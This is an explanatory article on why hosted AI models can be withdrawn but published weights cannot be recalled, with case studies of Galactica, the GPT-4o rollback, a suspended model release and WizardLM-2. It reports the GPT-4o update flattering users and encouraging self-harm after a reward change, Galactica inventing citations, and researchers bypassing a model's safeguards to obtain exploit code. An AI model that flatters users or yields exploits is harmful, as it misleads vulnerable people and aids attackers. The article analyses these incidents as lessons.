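# Withdrawn AI model releases and why published weights cannot be recalled

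## Hosted models, downloadable weights and what can be taken back

A company that runs an AI model only on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, but once people have downloaded a model, their copies stay on their machines whatever the company does.

Developers have withdrawn both hosted and downloadable models, sometimes within days of release, for reasons such as a skipped safety check or harmful use by the public. The announcements tend to sound alike, but how much a withdrawal achieves depends mostly on where the model's weights are.

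### Weights, platforms and copies

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the output is good enough. A large model has billions of them, stored in one or more files. The software needed is free and easy to find, so anyone with the files and strong enough hardware can run the model.

With a hosted model, users send requests through a website or programming interface, and the weights never leave the provider's servers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training code and data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They rank models by how much access outsiders have. The most closed models can't be used by anyone outside the company.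 Next come models that the public uses through an app, such as the image generator Midjourney v7, then models that programmers call from their own software, and then models that customers can train further through the provider's interface, as OpenAI allows with GPT-5. The provider can still end access to all of these, but not to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, because their weights have already been published.

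Most downloads of open weights start at a hosting platform, a site where people publish and download model files. This differs from a hosted model, whose file the provider keeps. The main platform is Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy for about $12.9 billion. Civitai is another. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said Hugging Face had more than 18 million users. The site listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on using weights alone to work out which models descend from which.

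Many of those listings are mirrors or derivatives of other listings. A mirror is a copy of a model's files published by someone other than the developer. A derivative is a new model made by training another model's weights further, compressing them or merging them with those of a second model.

"Taking a model back" can mean several things. In a withdrawal, the developer stops offering the model, which says nothing about copies that other people already hold. In a rollback, the provider moves users from a new version back to an earlier one. A recall goes further: people return or delete the copies in their hands, or somebody disables them. (Some laws define the word in their own way.)

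In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

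### How weights spread

To release downloadable weights, a developer creates a repository on a platform, which is a folder with its own version history. It then uploads the weights, a settings file and usually a description. The developer controls everything until the upload, and it still has some choices about the page afterward. On Hugging Face, it can gate the repository so that people must request access first, or disable the button that lets other users duplicate it.

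People can then download the weights within hours, even for a large model. The largest WizardLM-2 model, which Microsoft researchers published and then deleted in April 2024, has 141 billion parameters (learned numbers). At two bytes per parameter, a common format, its files total 282 GB, or 2,256 gigabits at eight bits per byte. A line that carries one gigabit per second moves them in a little under 38 minutes. Real transfers run slower than the rated speed, but even at half speed the download takes about an hour and a quarter. A household connection of 100 megabits per second needs more than six hours.

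A few hours of availability is therefore enough to copy a model near the top of the size range, and most downloads are of much smaller models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 of the leading open language models and found that roughly three quarters of all downloads went to models under 10 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 16 GB, which the fast line copies in about two minutes.

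The developer can still stop new downloads from its own page by deleting the repository. If access is gated, it can instead stop approving requests, which blocks anyone it has not already approved.

Once someone has downloaded the weights to a laptop, a university cluster or a rented cloud server, the developer no longer controls them. The model runs without any connection to the company that made it, which is a large part of the appeal. Bengio and colleagues list among the benefits of open weights that users can keep sensitive data on their own devices, and that researchers and small firms can study and adapt models they could never afford to train. But the developer can't see who is running the model or what they are using it for.

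Many people then want a smaller file. The usual method, quantization, rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits to store, which loses some quality. At four bits per weight, the 141-billion-parameter model shrinks from 282 GB to about 70 GB, which the fast line carries in under ten minutes. The saving matters most for the hardware needed to run the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the frontier misuse they worry about would come mainly from well-resourced actors. Quantization lowers that barrier, though a 70 GB model is still too big for an ordinary laptop.

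Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download logs in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and describe a new layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other developers' models. Among models that first appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, which repackages models for a program that runs them on personal computers. It had 16.4% of the total, against 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for that of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Many people therefore get a model without visiting its developer's page, and deleting that page does not remove the intermediary's copy.

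Other people train the weights further on legal documents, a minority language or, in some cases, examples chosen to remove the model's refusals. This produces a new set of weights, which others build on in turn. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees, some many generations deep, through 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand found that by February 2026 about 69% of the new derivatives they tracked descended from Qwen. Those derivatives would still work if Alibaba deleted every Qwen repository.

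The developer also cannot easily list the models derived from its original. Hugging Face has a tag for identifying a model's parent, but the platform's records of these relationships have gaps, and Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to fill them in for the most downloaded models. The developer can publish a corrected version of the original, but as Tse and colleagues observe, that helps only where people downstream choose to adopt it.

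Copying a model within Hugging Face takes very little effort. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* explains that a user can open a menu on the model's page, select "Duplicate this model", and have a copy under their own account almost at once. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* describes how the platform splits each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and keeps only one copy of each chunk, under a short code computed from its contents. Copying is fast because the platform transfers only these codes and leaves the data where it is, so a 282 GB model can be copied without anyone sending the 282 GB again.

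Gating a Hugging Face repository or disabling duplication blocks the duplicate button, but anyone who has the files can still upload them again under another name. Hugging Face's instructions describe this route for people who want to keep a local copy. The developer can delete its own repository but has to ask the owner or the platform to remove anyone else's.

Some mirrors are not hosted on any platform. Pirate Face publishes open models as torrents, which let people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it. It also provides checksums so that downloaders can confirm their file is identical to the original. No single company can delete a torrented file for everyone, but the site exaggerates when it advertises links that "can never be taken down", because a torrent stops working when the last person stops sharing it.

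Finally, other firms load the weights onto their own servers and sell access. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to models, handles so much of this traffic that Lambert and Brand use its records as a second measure of which open models people run. Their customers are again using a hosted model, but the reseller, rather than the original developer, can switch it off. Lambert and Brand add that cloud services may also keep their own copy of the weights, in which case the service can continue uninterrupted after the original page is gone.

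### What a download count measures

A developer checking how far a model has spread will look first at the "downloads last month" figure on its page, which counts requests to the platform's servers over a rolling 30-day window.

A repository may hold dozens of files, so Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, by default a small settings file such as config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file counts as a download, even one that asks only for information about the file, so the count can rise without anyone downloading the weights. For GGUF, a format popular for compressed models, every file counts separately, so a person who copies a repository with ten compressed versions adds ten downloads.

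Much of the download traffic is automated. Longpre and colleagues note that automatic tests for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. To measure real use more closely, they counted at most one download per user per day, and for some comparisons they excluded downloads of models more than a year old.

Download counts also understate use. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts once, and copies downloaded from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope, don't count at all.

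Even a model's all-time download count can fall. In June 2026, a user reported on Hugging Face's forum that the count for one Qwen model had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had lost about a tenth of its total. Hugging Face replied in the thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, that this was a known issue and the team was working on it.

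Download counts are still useful for comparing models, since Lambert and Brand found that they closely track the other available measures of use. But they are a poor guide to how many copies remain after a withdrawal. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month. The number of people who downloaded it could be far smaller, and the number running it could be larger or smaller than the number who downloaded it.

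### A one-way decision

Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled," and add that the existing copies cannot all be rolled back. Tse and colleagues, whose framework the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai published in November 2026, write that a developer can open a closed model at any later date, but "open-weight models cannot be retroactively closed". Z.ai's endorsement makes this somewhat more credible, because the company publishes open weights itself and the framework argues at length for their benefits.

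Because published weights can't be recalled, a developer with doubts about releasing a model has a reason to keep it hosted and wait. If the doubts prove groundless, it can publish the weights later, though it will have lost some time and outside users will have gone without them in the meantime. There may still be good reasons to publish, since delay has drawbacks and many models are too weak to do much damage.

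Saying that weights "cannot be recalled" also means that no one can guarantee every copy is gone. Bengio and colleagues accept that when platforms remove a model, many casual wrongdoers will fail to find it, while motivated ones can still get a copy that someone has stored or re-uploaded. Of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face when Longpre and colleagues took their data, more than half had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, including automated requests. If the developer of one of those deletes it within hours, it may be that nobody else has a copy, but the developer has no way to check.

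## Withdrawing a hosted model: Galactica and later cases

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each withdrawn a hosted model within days of releasing it. Meta closed its Galactica demo in November 2022, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Unlike the other two companies, Meta had also published its model's weights, and it took down only the demo.

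### What Meta built

Galactica was a family of five language models for science, made by the Papers with Code team at Meta AI. The largest had 120 billion parameters. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, describe a training set of 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83% of which came from some 48 million scientific papers. The rest was mostly computer code, reference works and databases of things like proteins and chemical compounds. Other language models of the time learned largely from unfiltered web pages, and the team wanted to know whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would be enough.

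The team also put special markers around each citation in the training text, so that a researcher could write a sentence and have the model predict which paper to cite. Galactica's results were good for 2022. It scored 68.2% on recalling equations, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3, and 20.4% on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 8.8% for Google's PaLM, which was four and a half times as large.

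Taylor and colleagues proposed that a language model could write the review articles and encyclopedia entries that a search engine can only point to, as well as lecture notes. They called this "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge". Meta promoted Galactica in similar terms, saying it could summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate wiki articles and more, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023).

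### Two days online

Meta opened the Galactica demo to the public on 15 November 2022. Users could type in a topic and get back text that looked like a paper or an encyclopedia entry.

Users soon began posting Galactica's bad outputs. Gizmodo listed a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass, a false story about Stanford researchers building software to find gay people on Facebook, and a passage stating that Black people "don't have a language of their own". VICE's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* reported that academics found the model citing papers that don't exist and crediting them to real researchers. This fault is particularly awkward in a scientific tool because readers rely on citations to check everything else.

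Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tried the demo and told his followers that its answers were wrong or biased in every case but sounded authoritative. He predicted, in posts reproduced by Silicon Republic, that such text would slip into real scientific submissions and be hard to detect. Enric Domingo, a machine learning engineer cited in the same article, liked the demo at first because it gave its sources. After more testing, he found that it did so only when writing a wiki article, and he suspected that many of those sources were inaccurate or missing.

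The demo had a content filter. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* notes that requests about "racism" or "AIDS" produced only a message that the query had failed the content filters. The filter seems to have screened queries but not answers, so critics could complain both that it blocked legitimate fields of research and that it did nothing to stop racist answers to innocent-looking questions.

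Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wanted Meta to add filters against misuse and said researchers should test their models for such hazards before release. In CNET's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022), he added that Meta's AI division had no safety team, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Meta took the demo down on Thursday 17 November. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) prints the team's full statement, which gave no reason for the decision. The team thanked people for their feedback and said "we have paused the demo for now", adding that the models were still available to researchers.

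People at Meta later gave several explanations for withdrawing Galactica. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, said the team had been "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter", Gizmodo reported, and complained publicly that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". A spokesperson called Galactica a research experiment and "not a source of truth". A year later Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that the company had acted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said Meta had released the model without a guide to responsible use and had "probably misjudged" what people would expect of it.

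These accounts can all be true, but Pineau's is the most convincing on the motive, because she concedes something to the critics. She is less convincing when she says that Galactica was a low-key research release and that the public suddenly expected a product, since the team had proposed in its own paper to replace the search engine.

ChatGPT's success makes LeCun's side of the argument look better. OpenAI released it less than two weeks after the Galactica demo closed, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users within two months, even though it also made things up. OpenAI had warned of the problem in its launch announcement, and a wrong answer is easier to forgive from a general chatbot than in an encyclopedia entry with references. Still, it's hard to argue that invented facts alone made Galactica unfit for the public in 2022.

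### The tests Meta had run

Meta had tested Galactica for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and the model did better overall than the models the team compared it with.

The bias test CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs where the model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, so a model with no preference would score 50%. Taylor and colleagues report 60.5% for Galactica, 67.2% for GPT-3 and 69.5% for OPT, an earlier Meta model. Galactica did worst of the three on stereotypes about age, however. On StereoSet, a similar test where higher is better, Galactica scored 65.6 and the other two about 60.

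To measure toxicity, the team had the model continue each of 5,000 sentence openings 25 times, then ran the continuations through an automatic classifier. Galactica's continuations were substantially less toxic than the other models'. But each was only 20 tokens long, about fifteen English words, while the demo wrote whole articles. Toxicity classifiers are designed to detect hostile or obscene language, so a calm paragraph that recommended eating crushed glass would probably pass.

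The test closest to what went wrong was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. Galactica chose the right answer 26% of the time, against 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM, another open model. Taylor and colleagues noted that Galactica beat the other models, but said that absolute performance was "still low" and concluded that clean training data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Meta therefore had a warning before it launched the model.

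The team's paper also warns that citation prediction favored popular papers and would probably need extra machinery before production use. It describes a way to verify the model's output as "critical for production applications". The model's Hugging Face page, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, cautions against production use without safeguards because language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods.

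Meta tested Galactica with short continuations, sentence pairs and multiple-choice questions, but the public would ask it for full articles on any subject, sometimes to make it look bad. The paper's section on toxicity and bias has no test with such requests, though there is no sign that Meta forgot to run a required check. A few colleagues trying to break the demo for an afternoon might well have found the faults that outsiders found in two days.

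### What Meta left online

Meta withdrew the demo website where the public could type in requests. A day after the demo closed, on 18 November, a staff member also disabled the small box for trying the model on its Hugging Face page, according to the page's edit history (Hugging Face, 2022). The weights remained in place after both changes.

Researchers could still download the models without asking, though some readers of the team's statement thought they would now have to request them. Twelve days after the shutdown, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the model's code. In July 2026 the page for the largest version still offered the weights under a noncommercial license and showed 701 downloads in the previous month. Microsoft's Azure cloud catalog also lists the smallest version, in an entry last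 updated in May 2023, six months after the demo closed.

Other researchers also built on the weights. The withdrawal did not stop a group at Ohio State University from training the 6.7-billion-parameter version further to make a chemistry model, listed on Hugging Face as *LlaSMol-Galactica-6.7B*.

Closing the demo still had a large effect on casual users. The biggest Galactica model is about 240 GB at two bytes per parameter, far more than a home computer can handle, and running even the small ones requires some programming knowledge. Most people who had been making fake wiki articles for fun would have stopped, though someone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk could have carried on using the published weights.

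Meta was more careful with its next language model, Llama, in February 2023. It made researchers fill out a form to get the weights, and when asked why, LeCun cited the reaction to Galactica. Within about a week, according to VentureBeat, someone had posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had an easier task in April 2025, because GPT-4o ran only as a hosted model and the company still had the previous version. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

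OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a fuller account. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised almost anything that users proposed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the flattery without changing the weights. On Monday the company began moving users back to the old version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

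The update had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. In one of them, OpenAI added a reward signal, a score used in training to push a model toward some answers and away from others, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

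OpenAI's automated tests of the update before launch mostly looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old one, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged flattery, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the user trial, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

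The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI says it judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that has learned to please people will do well on those ratings. The safety tests that could block a launch didn't help either, since they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the people at risk here were ordinary users asking for advice.

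OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behavior problems block future launches even when the metrics are good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly, because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Meta and OpenAI chose to withdraw their models, but Anthropic withdrew its models under a government order. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

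At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. As Froman (2026) pointed out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, US citizens were still allowed to use Fable in theory, but they lost access along with everyone else.

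The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration feared that hostile actors could do the same, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow bypass did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. No customer held a copy of the weights, so this was a withdrawal rather than a recall in the sense used here. When the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The models it tried included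 Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models that an order to Anthropic could not affect.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the public record of the technical dispute comes mostly from the company because the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little that the reported technique would have given them. The government may have been worried about bypasses that nobody had found yet. That fear is more reasonable, and Anthropic partly shares it, saying that probably no model can be made fully resistant to bypasses.

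The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers using Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds regained access to Fable slightly later.

Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Within days, some users complained that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

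Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models. The administration has since developed an arrangement that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a licensing system in practice. As of October 2026, the government had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### The steps of a hosted withdrawal

The three companies worked under very different pressures, but a provider withdrawing a hosted model has roughly the same jobs to do:

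1. Decide how much to withdraw. It may be enough to remove one feature, one version or one group of users. Anthropic would have had a narrower option if it had known its users' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls for this.
2. Apply a stopgap if there is one. OpenAI changed its system prompt within hours, before it was ready to replace the model.
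3. Choose what users will get instead. A rollback needs an earlier version that still works and enough servers to run it. Anthropic's customers could switch to its other models, while visitors to Galactica got nothing.
4. Close every route to the model, including the programming interface, cloud companies that resell access and demos on other sites.
5. Move the traffic and watch for new faults. With hundreds of millions of users this can take a day even when everyone agrees that it's urgent.
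6. Tell users what happened, what they should use in the meantime and whether the model is coming back.
7. Fix the fault, test the repair on the behavior that caused the withdrawal, and restore access gradually. Some models never get this far. Meta had only "paused" Galactica's demo, but a year later it still hadn't returned.

A developer under a government order may have to complete the first few steps in one evening. It can also do them in the wrong sequence, for example by announcing a shutdown while a reseller is still serving the model.

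### What switching off a model can't undo

People keep whatever a model produced for them before it was withdrawn. Users had copied Galactica's fake articles into posts and news stories before the demo closed, usually as warnings. If anyone had put one into a scientific manuscript, as Black feared, closing the demo would not have removed it or helped the journal identify its source. Likewise, a program that Fable wrote on 11 June kept running on 13 June, whether it was a useful tool or an attack.

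A provider also cannot take back advice that somebody has followed. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for several days before OpenAI restored the old one, which protected people only in later conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior can raise concerns about mental health and risky decisions. It has not said how many people were harmed, and this would be hard to find out because many of them would have had no reason to connect a bad decision with a software update.

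A host has one advantage in dealing with past misuse, because it may have records. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable so that it could investigate bypasses and detect attacks. Such records let a company look for other people who used the same technique, close their accounts and perhaps warn victims. Retention also reduces customers' privacy, and Anthropic says the policy carried real costs with its customers.

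Withdrawing a model can itself do harm, mainly to people who have come to depend on it. GPT-4o's users lost little, since they got back a version they had been using the week before. Anthropic's customers had no notice, and those who had built Fable into their products had to switch to a weaker model that evening or stop offering the service. Mythos's users were looking for security holes to fix, so an order meant to prevent cyberattacks took the tool away from defenders for at least two weeks. Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos when Fable returned.

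Customers may still face disruption after a withdrawn model returns. Fable's new classifier sent some routine coding tasks to Opus 4.8, so a request that had worked in a customer's software on 10 June could get a different answer in July. The customer couldn't keep the earlier setup, which is one reason some businesses prefer weights they can store themselves.

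## Deleting published weights after a missed check: WizardLM-2

Microsoft researchers announced WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and published its weights, but deleted the model within hours after realizing that they had skipped a required test. People who had already downloaded the weights could keep using the model. In 2026 people were still downloading copies, and several companies were selling access to it.

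News reports at the time mentioned no harm from the model, and few companies could have acted much faster. The episode is therefore a fairly good test of what deletion alone achieves.

### What the researchers released

The WizardLM team was part of Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing and specialized in training language models on material written by other language models. The first WizardLM was a version of Meta's Llama trained on machine-written instructions, and the team later made versions for programming and mathematics.

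The WizardLM team built the largest WizardLM-2 model on Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral AI had released only the week before. Mixtral 8x22B was a base model, which could continue a piece of text but had no special training in following instructions, so the team added that training. Microsoft deleted the announcement describing the method, but someone copied it onto the page for a compressed version of the model, Ollama's *WizardLM 2*. According to the announcement, AI did nearly all the work of this training. Several language models held simulated conversations, judged one another's answers and suggested improvements, and the team trained WizardLM-2 on the results.

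The announcement also helps explain why so many people wanted the model. The team reported that, in blind comparisons, human judges rated the largest version slightly below OpenAI's GPT-4 from November 2023 and well above the GPT-4 from March 2023. The headline of Abhyankar (2024), *WizardLM-2 Is Now Removed, But It Did Outperform GPT-4*, must refer to the March version. The comparison results were the team's own, and it had not yet published the paper with the details. Neither the announcement nor the model's card, the description on its download page, reports any safety test.

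The team announced three sizes, with 7 billion, 70 billion and 141 billion parameters, but apparently published only the smallest and the largest. The main surviving copy of the largest, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, links to a re-upload of the 7B model but not to a 70B. *WizardLM-2 70B*, an entry on the model comparison site LLM Reference, gives the status of the weights as "unknown" and lists no company selling access. The entry also describes the 70B as released and later recalled, but that may just be the history of the whole family applied to one model. If the 70B had been online for even an hour or two, somebody would probably have saved it, since several people saved the largest model and the 70B's files would have been half the size.

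### From release to re-upload

Accounts of the release date differ by a day. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which quotes the technology publication The Information, gives Tuesday 16 April. The model's card and the team's post on X are dated Monday 15 April, and OctoAI, a company that hosted open models for customers, also gives that date. Beijing is 12 hours ahead of New York in April, which may explain the difference.

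OctoAI hurried to put the largest model on its own servers, and Microsoft withdrew the original almost as soon as the hosted version was ready. The files disappeared from Hugging Face and GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the old links led to error pages. Slashdot's readers were arguing about the deletion by midday on Tuesday.

The team apologized on X on 16 April for having "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process", namely toxicity testing, and said it was completing the test quickly. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the post. The developers also promised to release the model again after the test, according to teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*.

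Other people had put the model back online by then, or did so within hours. The file history at Hugging Face shows that a user called alpindale uploaded the largest version on 16 April, the day of the apology. That copy became the main mirror. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had re-uploaded the model to Hugging Face and GitHub, and concluded that it "effectively can never be removed from the internet". Android Authority found that even the WizardLM channel on Discord, a chat service, linked to a list of mirrors.

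Copying the weights took no special skill. Anyone with a fast connection could download the largest model's files in under an hour, and the team had left them up for several hours. People who mirrored the files did not have to hide them either. Alpindale's copy stayed on Hugging Face, the platform from which Microsoft had deleted its own. teiss reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was disappointed by the removal and that his company was looking for a solution with Microsoft.

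### The check that the team missed

The team said it had missed toxicity testing, which Meta had done for Galactica, but the rule it broke seems to have been broader. An employee familiar with the process told The Information that no one at Microsoft could publish an AI model without approval from the company's Deployment Safety Board. The board tested whether a model could carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

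Microsoft (2023) described the board more narrowly in a policy paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, as a body it ran jointly with OpenAI under procedures dating from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds for frontier models, the most advanced ones. If a model crossed a threshold, the board had to review it before its first release or before anyone built it into a product. The teams responsible documented how they had found, measured and limited the model's risks, including through attacks by testers and outside evaluations where appropriate. GPT-4 went through this process. Microsoft then carried out its own review of the finished product.

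It isn't obvious that WizardLM-2 would have needed the board's approval under those rules. It was a derivative of a model that anyone could already download, and its team described it as slightly weaker than a version of GPT-4 already on the market. Microsoft may have extended the requirement to all models by April 2024, or the employee may have been describing a related check under the same name. The first seems more likely, because the team's apology refers to a "new release process".

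It is also not entirely clear how much the team skipped. If the board had approved WizardLM-2 without a toxicity test, it would have been partly at fault. The Information's account suggests that the model more likely never got as far as board approval.

The team said the lapse happened because it hadn't released a model for months and was "unfamiliar with the new release process". That is believable, but it explains only why the researchers forgot. A company with a mandatory review might be expected to have some way of stopping people who forget, and any safeguards Microsoft had did not prevent the upload. Anyone with write access to a Hugging Face repository can upload a model to it, and the platform does not check whether the developer's employer has approved. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media and has given no public account of how the release got through.

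Microsoft had bypassed the joint board before. In 2022 it tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, also describes a test in India without the committee's approval. Microsoft seems to have skipped approval deliberately in India, whereas the WizardLM team seems to have done so by mistake, but in both cases a team was able to release a model to the public without the required approval. The Indian test ran on Microsoft's servers, so the company could have ended it at any time.

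On 27 March 2024, 19 days before the release of WizardLM-2, Microsoft (2024) sent its views on open weights to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. In the letter, chief responsible AI officer Natasha Crampton warned that a developer that publishes weights can't monitor or prevent misuse by the people who download them. She recommended a risk assessment before any release. Where wide distribution made a risk worse, she suggested releasing in phases, so that the developer could catch problems on a smaller scale before it could no longer "take back" the weights.

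The WizardLM team could easily have followed this advice by running the model on Microsoft's servers for a week before publishing the weights. OctoAI set up a hosted version within hours. The delay would have annoyed some people who wanted to run the model themselves, but far less than the deletion did.

### A test by outsiders

Without waiting for Microsoft's results, OctoAI had Vijil, a company that sells tests of AI systems, run a toxicity test that same week on the largest WizardLM-2 and two other models. These were Mixtral 8x22B, the base model the team had started from, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a smaller model already trained to follow instructions. OctoAI called the Mixtral 8x7B family the most popular open language model.

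Vijil gave each model 9,900 prompts in nine categories. Some came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive text. An AI model designed to attack other models generated more, and human experts wrote the rest. Vijil chose the most provocative prompts in each category and had a separate model check the answers for toxicity. The scores below are the percentage of prompts that each model passed, starting with the category where the base model did worst. The last two rows are recalculated from the category scores.

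| Category | Prompts | Mixtral 8x22B base | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | WizardLM-2 8x22B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Insult | 1,000 | 75.6 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 79.8 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| Identity attacks | 1,000 | 86.8 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Flirtation | 1,000 | 93.0 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Sexually explicit | 1,000 | 93.7 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Threat | 1,000 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 |
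| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96.0 |
| Continuation | 2,850 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Published total** | 9,900 | 89.46 | 92.93 | 98.33 |
| Plain average of the nine scores | | 89.46 | 98.49 | 98.33 |
| Share of all prompts passed | | 90.41 | 98.63 | 98.87 |

One of the published averages does not match the scores above it. OctoAI printed 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but the model's nine scores add up to 886.4, which gives an average of 98.49. The published averages for WizardLM-2 (885.0 / 9 = 98.33) and the base model (805.1 / 9 = 89.46) do match their scores.

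Weighting the categories unequally can't explain the gap, because an average is never lower than its lowest input, and that model's lowest score was 95.4. Either the total or at least one category score must be wrong. An error in the total is the simpler explanation.

In the published totals, WizardLM-2 scored more than five points higher than a model that many businesses were already using, but with the error corrected, the two are practically level.

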